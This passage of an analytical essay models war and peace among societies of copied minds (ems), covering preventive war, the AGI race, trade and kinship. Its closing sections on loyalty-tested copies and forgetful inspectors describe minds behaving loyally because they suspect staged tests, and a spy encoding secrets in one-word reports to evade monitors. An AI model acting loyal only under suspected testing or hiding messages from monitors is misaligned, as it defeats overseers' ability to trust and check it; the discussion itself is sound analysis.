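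Fearon showed in 1995 that an advantage in striking first narrows the bargaining range in this way. In this example, with losses of 0.1 each, the range disappears once a surprise attack can disable a third of the victim's computers. With losses of 0.01 each, it disappears once the attack can disable about 4% of them. If war caused very little loss, even a minor weakness in a city's network could make peace unstable.

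### A six-week lead

Fast growth also makes small differences in timing matter much more. If two economies each double every three weeks and one starts six weeks earlier, it will be four times as large as the other. If they each grow at 3% a year, the same head start makes the first economy only about 0.3% larger. At that rate, it would need to start 47 years earlier to be four times as large.

Shulman argues that with growth this fast, a state that allowed superorganisms might outpace states that banned or lacked them, and could soon have "a preponderance of economic and military power". With a large enough lead, it could disarm the others. Some states with bans might drop them to avoid falling behind.

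A small gap in growth rates could produce a large lead. Suppose two states start out equal, and one doubles every three weeks while the other doubles every four. The first will be twice as large as the second after 12 weeks and 16 times as large after 48.

It's less clear that such a gap would last. Hanson expects growth in an em economy to depend more on adding inputs, such as machines, and less on innovation than growth does today. If so, two cities that build the same machines should grow at similar rates unless laws hold one back. Shulman's argument is strongest when some states ban a very productive way of using copies and their rivals don't.

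The economist Bryan Caplan rejects Hanson's growth estimate. In a 2016 Econlib post, he wrote that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. In the comments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which part of the infrastructure no amount of technology could double in a year. Another reader pointed out that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection. These replies show that fast doubling may be physically possible, but they don't address the political and social bottlenecks. If the economy doubled once a year, a six-week lead would amount to about 8% growth.

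### Attacking before the balance shifts

A lead alone gives neither side a reason to attack. If both cities keep doubling every three weeks, the ratio stays at 4 to 1, and they can agree on terms that reflect it. But if the leader expects its lead to shrink, it may prefer to fight while it is still ahead.

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes, but the war destroys a share d of each. A's chance of winning is p if it fights now and p − s if it waits. Attacking now is therefore worth 2p(1 − d) to A on average.

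If A waits, B can give it at most the whole of the first prize, which is worth 1. By the second period B is stronger, and it needs to offer A only what A could expect from fighting then, which is (p − s)(1 − d). B might promise to be more generous, but A couldn't enforce the promise. So A attacks now if:

2p(1 − d) > 1 + (p − s)(1 − d)

This simplifies to:

(p + s)(1 − d) > 1

Say A has four times as many soldiers as B and an 80% chance of winning. If war would destroy 30% of both prizes, A attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 63 percentage points, to about 17%. If war would destroy only 2%, a fall of 22 points is enough. Making war less destructive therefore raises the danger of war here, whereas when A's problem was guessing how much B would lose from war, reducing all losses in proportion left the chance of war unchanged.

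Fast growth could bring about such a shift within months. Suppose A is four times as large as B but doubles every four weeks, while B doubles every three. A's chance of winning would fall by 22 points in about 18 weeks and by 63 points in about 51 weeks. If A's economy grew at 3% a year and B's at 4%, the 22-point fall would take about 110 years.

The prizes could grow too. If the later prize is worth F times the first, A attacks when (p + Fs)(1 − d) is greater than 1. The table compares equal prizes (F = 1) with a later prize four times as large (F = 4), as six weeks of growth would make it.

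| A's chance of winning now | Value of the later prize | Fall needed if war destroys 30% | Fall needed if war destroys 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 63 points | 22 points |
| 80% | 4 | 16 points | 6 points |
| 50% | 1 | No fall is enough | No fall is enough |
| 50% | 4 | 23 points | 13 points |

Only a side that is already ahead has a reason to attack when the prizes are equal, but an evenly matched side can also have one when the later prize is four times as large. Suppose two cities are equally matched, but one is about to start copying its workers six weeks before the other. The slower city's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 20%, which is enough to make it attack at once, even if the war would destroy 30% of everything.

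Whether a leader would attack depends largely on how much they expect the war to destroy. If it would destroy half of two equal prizes, no shift in power would justify attacking, and a long war of attrition could easily be that destructive. The 2% column represents a quick victory, such as one city taking over another's computers undamaged, and cheap soldiers alone would not keep the destruction that low.

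### A thousand years of quarrels in one year

Caplan also argues that the speed of ems would make conflict more likely even if the balance of power never shifts. Ems would live through years in a single day, so a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up to a very high risk in each human generation.

If the risk of war is 0.1% in each subjective year, ems running at a thousand times human speed would go through a thousand such years in one calendar year. Their chance of avoiding war for that calendar year would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one war.

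Caplan was thinking of wars between ems and humans. He expected the risk to rise over time, because ems would develop their own identity and friendships within a few em generations. The arithmetic applies equally to two em cities, but a rising risk is less plausible between them, because many of their residents would belong to the same clans.

The calculation assumes that everything needed for a war speeds up along with the ems' thoughts. Insults, coups and changes of leader would speed up, and hacking might, but factories and missiles would not. If the risk of war were instead 0.1% per doubling of the economy, and the economy doubled every three weeks, the risk would be only 1.7% per calendar year. Wars caused by a change in the balance of hardware should occur at this slower rate.

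Slow weapons would also give fast minds more time to talk. A missile's half-hour flight would last about three weeks in subjective time, long enough for the two governments to negotiate. Hanson notes that even moving something across a city would seem very slow to a typical em. A surprise attack through a computer network would leave much less time.

So Caplan's argument is a good reason to expect more wars per calendar year if ems often go to war over grudges or politics. It is little help in estimating how often they would fight per year as they experience it, because the 0.1% is an assumption.

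### Why attacking first might not pay

A preventive war is worth fighting only if the victory lasts. Suppose A's attack leaves B with 5% of its hardware but misses its hidden archives. If B's economy doubles every three weeks, it could regain its old size in about 13 weeks unless A occupied it. It would still be behind A, but neutral investors could lend it more hardware, and many of its residents could keep working in other cities.

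In the two-period model, this could change whether A attacks. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to fall from 80% to 50%, the prizes are equal, and war would destroy 2% of each. Attacking is worth 1.57 to A and waiting is worth 1.49, so A attacks. Now suppose that whichever side loses has an even chance of recovering the position it would have had without the war. Attacking is then worth only 1.42, so A does better to wait.

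Fast rebuilding can also make an attack more attractive, because it repairs the winner's damage. If war destroys 30% of both prizes, a side with an 80% chance of winning attacks only if it expects that chance to fall by at least 63 points. If the factories can repair all the damage before the second period, a fall of 29 points is enough. Fast growth therefore discourages preventive war only if the loser can recover as well as the winner. Hidden archives would preserve the loser's skills, but the loser would also need hidden computers to run them on.

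Stealing a rival's production methods could make an attack unnecessary. Suppose the city that doubles every four weeks steals the methods of its smaller rival, which doubles every three, after six weeks. By then its lead will have shrunk from 4 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, and its chance of winning from 80% to 74%. If the two then grow at the same rate, its chance will fall no further. This six-point drop is far less than the 22 points needed to justify even a war with very small losses over equal prizes.

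Skills would be easier to copy than factories, and a city might not need to steal a brilliant pilot's archive if her clan would sell copies to both sides. But clans would fear mind theft so much that a city that stole an archive to avoid a war could start one.

### The race for advanced AI

Strategists are asking a similar question about the United States and China, because either might gain a large lead by building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. They add that AI systems able to copy themselves could come to outnumber humans. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can more easily disagree about who is ahead.

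The most dangerous case closely resembles the preventive-war model with a large shift in power and a war with small losses. According to a study by the research organisation RAND, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the benefits of being first to last. They would also have to believe that they could stop the rival without setting off a general war.

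Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits the version of the model with equal prizes, in which only the stronger side attacks. These are judgements about scenarios, though, and there are no past AGI races to check them against.

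Fearon doubts that AGI would shift the balance enough to justify an attack. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He argues that even a superintelligent system could not be confident of destroying every hidden launcher and submarine in one strike, because thousands of untested steps would all have to work. Factories would also have to build any new weapons, however brilliant the designs, and armies would have to learn to use them.

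If Fearon is right, a 4 to 1 lead matters much less than it does in Tullock's contest. A small em city could be safe from a large one if it could still wreck much of the larger city's hardware after being attacked. That threat should deter even the superorganisms Shulman describes, provided they care about losing computers as well as members. It would fail if the larger city could hack the smaller one's weapons and computers before they were used. Fearon thinks countries can guard against this by cutting their nuclear systems off from outside networks. He adds that if both sides worry about being hacked, each will be less sure its own attack would work, which might make both a little more cautious.

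The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also doubts that building AGI would automatically bring dominance. Its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which might not always work. The report nevertheless advises the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report as raising the possibility of attacks on Chinese data centres.

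CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and China could do the same to the United States. In another essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States win the race, then copy the results and put them to better use. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* doubts that American AI projects are secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. A state that expects to catch up by spying has less reason to strike first.

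A state that wanted to attack would have trouble choosing the moment. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises the idea that rivals should deter each other by threatening to strike any AI project that gets too far ahead. It argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Each side would have to watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". Em cities would have a similar problem if better training could transform an army without adding any machines.

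The leading state could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A promise backed by money may not be enough, because a sum that looks large today could look trivial after rapid growth. If an em city put up a bond worth a tenth of its economy, and that economy doubled every three weeks, the bond would be worth only 0.6% of the economy after 12 weeks. The leaders who made the promise might also change their minds, or lose power to others who never meant to keep it.

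Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. A government that doubts whether AGI can bring dominance, or expects any American lead to be temporary, may need only a little reassurance to hold back. Ems would have less doubt about growth, since they would already have seen what copying did to their economies, but they might still be unsure whether a lead in output would win a war.

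The remaining approach is to make an attack less likely to succeed. The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends spreading computing across protected data centres with spare capacity, so that no single site is critical. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of concentrating on winning the race. In the essay on deterrence, Mueller warns that such defences have to be paid for in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. An em city that spread out would also have to give up delay-free meetings.

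## Would self-sufficient clans and states lose a reason to keep the peace?

When two cities that trade with each other fight, they usually lose that trade as well as soldiers and hardware. A city that could copy a worker for every job might buy so little from its neighbours that it had almost no trade to lose. Economists call complete self-sufficiency autarky. In the bargaining model, it reduces the losses from war, just as replaceable soldiers do.

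Suppose two evenly matched cities would each lose the equivalent of only 0.01 of the disputed prize by going to war. The bargaining range then runs from 0.49 to 0.51. If war would also end trade worth 0.1 of the prize to each city, the range runs from 0.39 to 0.61, which is eleven times as wide.

Trade also helps keep the peace when one side has to guess the other's losses. In an earlier example, A would lose 0.01 in a war and B would lose somewhere between 0 and 0.02, and A's best demand carried a 25% chance of war. If both sides know that each would also lose 0.005 in trade, A's best demand is one that B is certain to accept, so the chance of war falls to zero. In this example, a city would have to become almost completely self-sufficient before the risk of war returned.

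Trade is less reassuring when only one side needs it. If B would lose trade worth 0.1 in a war and A would lose none, and A knows this, A can demand 0.60 of the prize and B will give in. If A has to guess how much B would lose, it is in the same position as a city with cheap soldiers whose neighbour lacks them, and will run a high risk of war to get a better deal.

The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), describes a similar objection from theorists who build formal models of war. They argue that dependence makes one side more peaceful but tempts the other to make threats, so the overall effect is unclear. They think trade helps for a different reason: it lets leaders prove their resolve by imposing sanctions that hurt their own people. Self-sufficient cities could not do this, because they would have no trade to give up.

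Self-sufficient clans and states would also have no exporters, so nobody's business would depend on good relations with the neighbours. Copeland cites Patrick McDonald's argument that exporters restrain aggressive leaders because they profit from peaceful trade.

### Did trade keep the peace among humans?

The British journalist Norman Angell made the best-known case for peace through trade in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that banking and commerce tied the industrial countries together so closely that a conqueror would damage its own economy. If a German army looted the Bank of England, for instance, the panic would spread to German banks. Germany and Britain went to war in 1914 despite these ties.

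Angell had argued that conquest would be unprofitable, not that nobody would attempt it. The First World War shows that large losses of trade are not enough to prevent a war, but finding out whether trade makes war less likely on average requires comparing many countries over many years.

According to Copeland, the first statistical studies generally found that states with more trade relative to their output had more peaceful relations. But countries may trade more because they already get on well. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Martin, Mayer and Thoenig tried to separate the two effects using data from 1950 to 2000. One of their methods used instrumental variables, which influence trade but should affect conflict only through trade. They looked at displays and uses of force as well as wars that killed at least 1,000 military personnel.

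They found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, and that this effect was surprisingly large for countries close together. But countries that were more open to trade with the whole world were more likely to fight. The economists argue that this is because a country with many trading partners depends less on each one. Suppose an em city gains 0.1 from trade. If all of it comes from one rival, the city loses 0.1 when the two go to war. If it comes equally from four cities, and three keep trading during a war with the fourth, the city loses only 0.025.

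A research brief from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, disputes the second finding. It reports that openness to world trade also promotes peace, especially between distant countries, while trade between two particular countries matters more if they are neighbours. Both studies find that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, which is the result that matters most for the argument from autarky.

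Trade may also affect alliances. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) models countries that choose their allies and decide whether to attack. Without trade, no network of alliances was both peaceful and stable. Trade gave countries more allies to protect them and less reason to attack an ally. The model implies that if five em cities stopped trading, no alliances among them could keep a lasting peace.

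Jackson and Nei point out that wars between states became much rarer after 1950, as alliances grew denser and more stable. The timing is weak evidence for their explanation, because nuclear weapons spread in the same period. They also found that countries trading heavily with their allies were less likely to be at war with anyone, a more specific prediction of their model.

### The fear of losing trade

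Realists, who think states care most about their own security, see dependence on trade as dangerous. A state that needs foreign oil may try to seize the oilfields before a rival can cut off the supply. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* reports considerable evidence both for this view and for the view that trade brings peace.

Copeland tries to reconcile them by arguing that expected trade matters more than present trade. Leaders will want peace if they expect to profit from trade for years, even if they trade little today, but they may consider war during a trade boom if they expect to lose access to markets or raw materials.

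He gives an example in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a debate about his book. A state produces 100 without trade and 110 with it. If its partner cuts off trade after the state has specialised, its output falls to 85. The state therefore has 25 at stake, not just the 10 it gained by trading.

Suppose the state's leaders expect a war to leave them with the equivalent of 95 on average. If they believe trade will continue with probability q, peace is worth 110q + 85(1 − q), so they prefer peace if q is above 40%. A self-sufficient state gets 100 from peace whether or not trade continues, so it has no reason to choose a war worth 95.

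But suppose war looks more profitable, worth 105. The self-sufficient state now prefers to attack, while the trading state prefers peace if q is above 80%. Self-sufficiency therefore makes a state less likely to attack if its leaders would fight only out of fear of losing supplies, but more likely to if they would fight for gain.

Copeland's most detailed case is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, after the Americans cut off Japan's oil. He argues that Japanese leaders expected to fall behind the United States and the Soviet Union, which both had plenty of oil. The Japanese tried three rounds of diplomacy to get the sanctions relaxed, and moved decisively towards war in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent.

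Patrick Shea, a reviewer in the roundtable, objected that a state worried about future trade would be expected to attack before it loses its oil. Copeland replied that great powers usually try to restore trade through diplomacy first. Another reviewer, Benjamin Fordham, pointed out that assassinations and other pressures had helped put uncompromising men in charge of Japan. Different men might have accepted decline rather than start a war that many of Japan's leaders expected to lose.

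Copeland also examined 40 periods of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991. He concluded, as quoted in Responsible Statecraft, that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong role in 30 of them. He claims that 86.7% of cases support his own theory, which would be 26 of those 30.

Fordham's main criticism is that all 40 periods ended in a crisis or a war. The sample leaves out long stretches of peace, such as the one between Britain and the United States after their quarrel over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If trade helped to keep that peace, Copeland's method would miss it. His cases are good evidence that fear of losing trade can contribute to war, but they can't show how often trade prevents it.

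Shea also argued that a state that loses its trade can rebuild the industries it gave up, so its output should eventually return from 85 to 100. Copeland answered that this recovery would help little if the state's rivals had reached 115 or 130 in the meantime. An em city could replace missing skills almost at once by training one worker for each job and copying her. But if a missing factory took three weeks to build, and rival economies doubled every three weeks, the city could fall far behind before the factory opened.

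### What would an em city still need from outside?

Skills should be the easiest thing for an em city to produce at home. It could buy one surgeon's archive and copy her as often as it liked, whereas a human city that lacks surgeons has to train them for years or keep attracting them from elsewhere. If war later broke out with the city that sold the archive, the em city would still have its surgeons.

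Sellers might try to prevent this. In 1994, Hanson compared trained emulations to software, which companies sell for much more than the cost of making another copy because they have to recover the cost of the first. He thought some families of copies would decide centrally how many copies to make, to control prices. A clan of surgeons might therefore rent out its members and refuse to sell archives, though it would struggle to enforce the rental contract against a city at war.

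Goods might travel less too. In Hanson's later scenario, physical transport seems so slow to ems that they make most things very close to where they use them. A one-hour delivery would feel like about six weeks to an em running at a thousand times human speed.

A large clan could also afford to learn every trade. Suppose an economy has 1,000 occupations and training one member costs 60, the invented figure used earlier for a soldier. Training one specialist in each occupation would cost 60,000, which is 0.06 per member for a clan of a million but 30 per member for a clan of 2,000.

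However, a clan that can do every job may not do them all equally well, so it can still gain from trade. Suppose two clans have 90 members each. A member of the first can handle two legal cases or one operation a day, and a member of the second can handle one legal case or two operations. Each clan wants equal numbers of both. On its own, the first clan would put 30 members on law and 60 on surgery, completing 60 cases and 60 operations a day. The second would do the reverse and get the same result. If they specialise and trade, they produce 180 cases and 180 operations in total, so each clan can have 90 of both, 50% more than it had alone.

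A city that contains both clans can get this gain without trading with other cities, so a self-sufficient clan is much less likely than a self-sufficient state. Hanson expects work teams to combine different styles of thinking, and in 1994 he suggested that a large family of copies might do badly at creative work because its members think alike. Competition should therefore push clans to work together, while cheap copying lets each city assemble all the clans it needs.

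Hardware would be much harder to produce at home, and even a modern state with excellent engineers can depend on a few foreign factories for it. In 2026 the Dutch company ASML sells all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips that require those machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-speed memory used alongside the processors in AI data centres.

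Part of this concentration comes from know-how that engineers have built up over decades, and copying minds would spread it quickly. The machines would spread more slowly. Hanson's estimate that the economy could double every few weeks assumes that factories, presumably including chip factories, can duplicate themselves that fast. If every city had such factories, they would have little reason to trade hardware. If only one city had them, it could stop every other city's growth by refusing to sell.

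It is hard to say whether that would make war more likely. If the other cities attacked, they would risk destroying the factories they needed, but by Copeland's argument they might attack anyway if they expected sales to stop. The seller would depend on its buyers less than they depended on it, so it might be tempted to threaten them. With a second supplier, the buyers would be less afraid of a cut-off, but they would also have less to lose from a war with either supplier.

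Em cities would also need raw materials and energy. A city whose residents can meet without delay is only about 15 kilometres across, which leaves little room for mines or power stations, so each city would have to control land outside its borders or buy from whoever did. Richard Maass noted in the roundtable that the great powers in Copeland's cases mostly fought over third regions, as Japan and Russia did over Manchuria, and rarely because one had cut off its own trade with the other. Two em cities that bought nothing from each other could therefore still fight over a copper mine.

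Investment might be a stronger tie than trade in goods. Hanson expects clans to own shares in the firms that employ them. A clan with members in two cities could own factories in both, and could lose some of them in a war between the cities even if the cities didn't trade goods. How much this discouraged war would depend on whether the clan had any influence over the two governments.

### Short people and tall people

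Hanson argued in 1994 that people also avoid fighting those they live among, using short and tall people as an example. He thought separated groups were more likely to fight, including neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under governments run by others, and slaves. He therefore warned against banishing emulations to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property.

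The argument fits clans better than cities. If members of every clan work side by side in every firm, a clan that rose up would be attacking its own colleagues and customers. Two self-sufficient cities would have much less contact, and their residents might have no customers, colleagues or friends across the border, though they would have fellow clan members there.

Living together does not reliably protect people from violence, however. Hutu and Tutsi people in Rwanda lived on the same hills, spoke the same language and often married each other. In April 1994, extremists in the government and army began to organise the murder of the Tutsi. Many of the killers were neighbours of their victims, and more than half a million people died.

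Short people, unlike the Rwandan killers, have no leaders, militia or list of members. A clan that acted as one body in finance and politics would be closer to an organised group, and each member would know exactly who belonged. Mixing might make a clan's members reluctant to fight their colleagues, but their organisation would make fighting them easier.

### Relatives who have to join the fight

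Some human societies are organised rather like a clan of copies. In a segmentary lineage society, people trace their descent through only the male or only the female line, and belong to a small group of close relatives within larger groups of more distant ones. They have a duty to help relatives in a dispute. A Bedouin proverb describes brothers who oppose each other, unite against their cousins, and join their cousins against the world. A quarrel between two distant relatives can therefore draw in everyone on both branches of the family.

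In *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2020) tested whether segmentary lineage societies fight more. They used ethnographies to classify 145 ethnic groups, 74 with segmentary lineages and 71 without, and counted the deadly incidents in each group's traditional territory between 1997 and 2014. The segmentary lineage societies had 104% to 116% more incidents, depending on which differences in country, geography and history they allowed for.

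To rule out other differences between the groups, they also compared 68 pairs of neighbouring societies in which only one was a segmentary lineage society. They divided the land within 60 kilometres of each shared border into squares ten kilometres wide. Conflict was higher on the segmentary lineage side by 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations, a measure of how much conflict varied from square to square.

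This is a small jump compared with the difference of 0.33 to 0.62 standard deviations between whole groups. One reason is that many people near a border belong to the group on the other side. Allowing for this in places with survey data made the border effect about 3.5 times larger.

Kinship seems to have had more effect on how conflicts grew than on how they began. The estimates imply that incidents without deaths were about twice as common in segmentary lineage societies as in other societies, and incidents with more than 100 deaths about nine times as common, though that last figure is very uncertain. Conflicts in segmentary lineage societies were also more likely to flare up again between the same opponents within months. In a typical year 18% of conflicts ended, and segmentary lineage organisation lowered the chance of a conflict ending by about eight percentage points. Its effect on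 whether a new conflict started was weaker and less certain.

Moscona and colleagues found no sign that poverty, inequality or exclusion from national politics explained the pattern. Dry months were associated with more fighting in segmentary lineage societies but had no clear effect in other societies, which again suggests that kinship turns small shocks into larger fights. Kinship had no clear effect in territories that contained a national capital, perhaps because the state was stronger there.

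### Would clans of copies behave like lineages?

A clan of copies would form an even neater family tree than a human lineage. Humans have two parents, so a society can sort everyone into separate lineages only by ignoring one parent. A copy has a single parent and separates from it on an exact date. Copies made from last year's archive would be close relatives, and those whose lines separated decades ago would be distant cousins.

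Em clans could also be enormous. Moscona and colleagues note that lineage groups can mobilise hundreds or thousands of people. Extrapolating from earlier eras, Hanson suggests that em communities would have about a trillion members. If a thousand clans made up nearly all of one such community, the average clan would have about a billion members in it.

But besides common descent, the researchers' definition required relatives to live near each other and lineages to settle political allegiances without a central authority independent of them. Hanson's clans would be spread through firms and cities with their own governments, courts and police. He expects favouritism towards clan members to be a serious problem, so clans might weaken those governments. As long as the governments worked, though, em cities would be more like the African territories with a capital, where lineage made no clear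 difference.

Courts could turn the duty to relatives into a reason for restraint. Hanson suggested in 1994 that the law might hold all copies of a mind responsible for what any one of them did, with fines where possible and insurance to share the cost. A clan that had to pay for its members' crimes would have a good reason to prevent them. In Yemen, according to an anthropologist whom Moscona and colleagues quote, a killing can create a debt between two tribes, and the victim's tribe may take revenge on someone only distantly related to the killer. A clan that expected revenge of this kind would have a reason to arm.

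It is also unclear how far the sense of duty would reach. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes asked whether a clan should count as one very rich individual or a huge number of very poor ones. Hanson leaned towards counting copies as separate individuals, because they would soon diverge, but he thought no one should be confident about it. They were discussing who deserves financial help, but the same divergence could weaken a copy's willingness to fight for a distant relative.

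Clans would be most like lineages if each had its own territory. A clan that filled a city and made everything it needed would have no outside customers to lose and no colleagues from other clans, and its members might feel obliged to join any fight. Shulman's superorganisms could live this way. But in the example of the lawyers and surgeons, a clan living alone would produce a third less than one that traded, so it would fall behind the mixed cities unless its members' loyalty saved at least that much on contracts, supervision and police.

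## Can copied minds coordinate well enough to keep the peace?

Loyalty would matter most to a clan where no court could enforce its agreements, as in dealings between rival cities. Shulman argues that copying would let trainers produce loyal minds on demand. A trainer could run copies of one saved mind through psychological tests and staged temptations, and monitor the emulation software as they made decisions. If the copies proved loyal, that would be good evidence that every later copy started from the same saved state would be loyal too, because each would begin with the same motives.

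Experience could still change a copy's loyalties. A superorganism's routine of deleting copies after short tasks would prevent this, because every replacement would start from the tested state and no soldier would run long enough to develop political ideas of her own. Shulman thinks such copies could act together even without laws to enforce their cooperation.

Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, so an em in a strange situation will suspect a test and behave especially well. This would make the tests more powerful. Suppose a ruler stages 99 false invitations to join a coup for every real one. An officer who is invited should think there is a 1% chance that the invitation is real. She should accept only if she would gain more than 99 times as much from a real coup as she would lose by failing the test, so she might behave loyally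 for years while hating the ruler.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that a clan could easily store in every member. Hanson doubts that values can be separated so easily from the rest of a large mind. When copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

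Resetting every copy to one saved state would prevent this drift, but the clan would lose much of what its members had learned. There may be no way to merge a copy who has spent a year on logistics with one who has spent it flying aircraft. Suppose a specialist produces 100 units of work at her own job, while an em trained for every job produces 70 at any of them. A clan that copied only the all-rounder would produce 30% less than a clan of specialists.

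The clan could instead keep a separate saved state for each job and test them all. Suppose testing one state costs as much as 1,000 years of an em's work. That is 0.1% of what a million copies of it produce in a year, but everything 1,000 copies produce in that time. Shulman's method would therefore be cheapest for large, uniform forces such as armies and police, and too expensive for most small specialities.

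Hanson expects workers who do the same range of tasks to be copies of one highly trained em (brain emulation), and to coordinate a little better as a result. But he sees no reason for that to produce much more unity on larger scales. Evolution and culture have already shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making ems more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. Shared aims don't guarantee good coordination either. For example, two equally devoted commanders who can't contact each other may both send their reserves to the same bridge.

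He also thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of what Shulman wants from loyalty. Before an em is copied, it can agree what resources the copy will start with and that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay to run. A clan would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving its members, and applying the same rules among its own members would take few extra resources.

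Hanson cites evidence from nature and history that values are less unified at larger scales. They are more unified within one brain than across a family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. Multicellular life, which Shulman mentions as an earlier case of the same kind of evolution, is a partial exception. Trillions of cells descended from one egg cooperate in a human body, and nearly all of them die without leaving descendants outside it. But separate bodies rarely merge into larger ones. Past limits on unity may also be weaker evidence about groups that can test, delete and restore their members.

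Other kinds of software might stay united more easily than ems would. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that if every copy of an AI were loyal to one person, the copies could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now. This depends on developers being able to make an AI loyal.

The disagreement matters most for armies. Hanson's alternative relies on contracts, which need someone to enforce them, so it suits workers inside a well-governed city. It is less useful to a government that fears its own generals, or to two cities with no authority above them. Rulers may therefore still want soldiers of the kind Shulman describes, even if contracts are better for ordinary business.

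### Choosing soldiers by lottery

Unity can keep a group orderly, but it can also help the group fight. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* rejects the idea that rational people would lose wars because each would rather be a civilian than a soldier. He imagines a community of AIs that can rewrite their own code. They would all rather fight an invader than surrender, but each would prefer that others do the fighting.

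Suppose a community has 1,000 members and needs 100 soldiers, half of whom will die for good. Each member thinks surrender would be as bad as a 20% chance of death. Before anyone knows who will fight, each member faces only a 5% chance of death in a war, so they all prefer to resist. But once a lottery has picked the soldiers, each soldier faces a 50% chance of death and would rather surrender. If everyone expects the soldiers to run away, the community has no army.

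Yudkowsky's AIs solve this by each changing its own code before the lottery so that, if picked, it will fight as effectively as possible, even if that means marching calmly to its death. For humans who can't do this, he suggests agreeing in advance to give the chosen soldiers drugs for courage and to shoot deserters. He distinguishes this from conscription as governments practise it, which he calls a tool of kings.

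In Hanson's scenario, ems can make only small changes to their own minds. But a clan could still produce soldiers by copying an em when she is willing to fight and sending the copies into battle while they are still willing.

Yudkowsky wanted to show that a rational society could defend itself, and that an enemy expecting a hard fight might leave it alone. The same lottery would work for an invasion if the members agreed that conquest would benefit them. Human aggressors have to worry about desertion and mutiny. Russian soldiers deserted in huge numbers in 1917, and Russia left the First World War the following spring, but an army of freshly restored copies might have gone on fighting.

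A superorganism of copied minds would have little trouble organising an attack, but it would have no rogue general or angry faction to break a treaty. How much its unity threatened its neighbours would depend on whether they could find out what it intended and make it keep its agreements.

### Inspectors who forget

A human arms inspector who sees enough to check that a city has no forbidden weapons may also see enough to help plan an attack on it. Shulman proposes a way to avoid this risk for two states that distrust each other and whose governments each consist of copies from one superorganism.

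Both states supply copies for joint inspection teams. Each team runs inside a program that protects its members from tampering, and anyone can read the program's code. The members check the sensor data together, then observe and test people in both states for breaches of the treaty. Each member has an independent way to alert the outside world, so neither side can silence the other. Ordinary messages must be short and public, which makes it hard to hide codes in them. The states also regularly restore the inspectors from earlier backups, so the inspectors forget what they have seen.

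Suppose a team may publish only one word a day, "clean" or "violation". A spy on the team could use the two words as a code, but she would need about 22,000 years to send a one-megabyte map. Small secrets are harder to protect, since ten days of reports could give a hidden site's number on a list of 1,000. Resetting the spy every night wouldn't stop her, because she could find the site again each day, check the date and send the next part of its number. But about half of her reports would be false alarms, and her colleague from the other side could contradict them.

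Shulman imagines that a state could run as many as one monitor for each of its other residents. At that ratio, monitors running at the same speed as the people they watched would take up half the state's computers. Random checks would need less computing power. If inspectors watched a random 5% of residents in each subjective hour, a conspirator would have a 77% chance of escaping notice for five hours but only a 0.6% chance for 100 hours.

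If a city needed five hours to turn its computers over to soldiers, inspectors running at a thousand times human speed would have about 5,000 subjective hours to spot the change, though a cyberattack could still surprise them.

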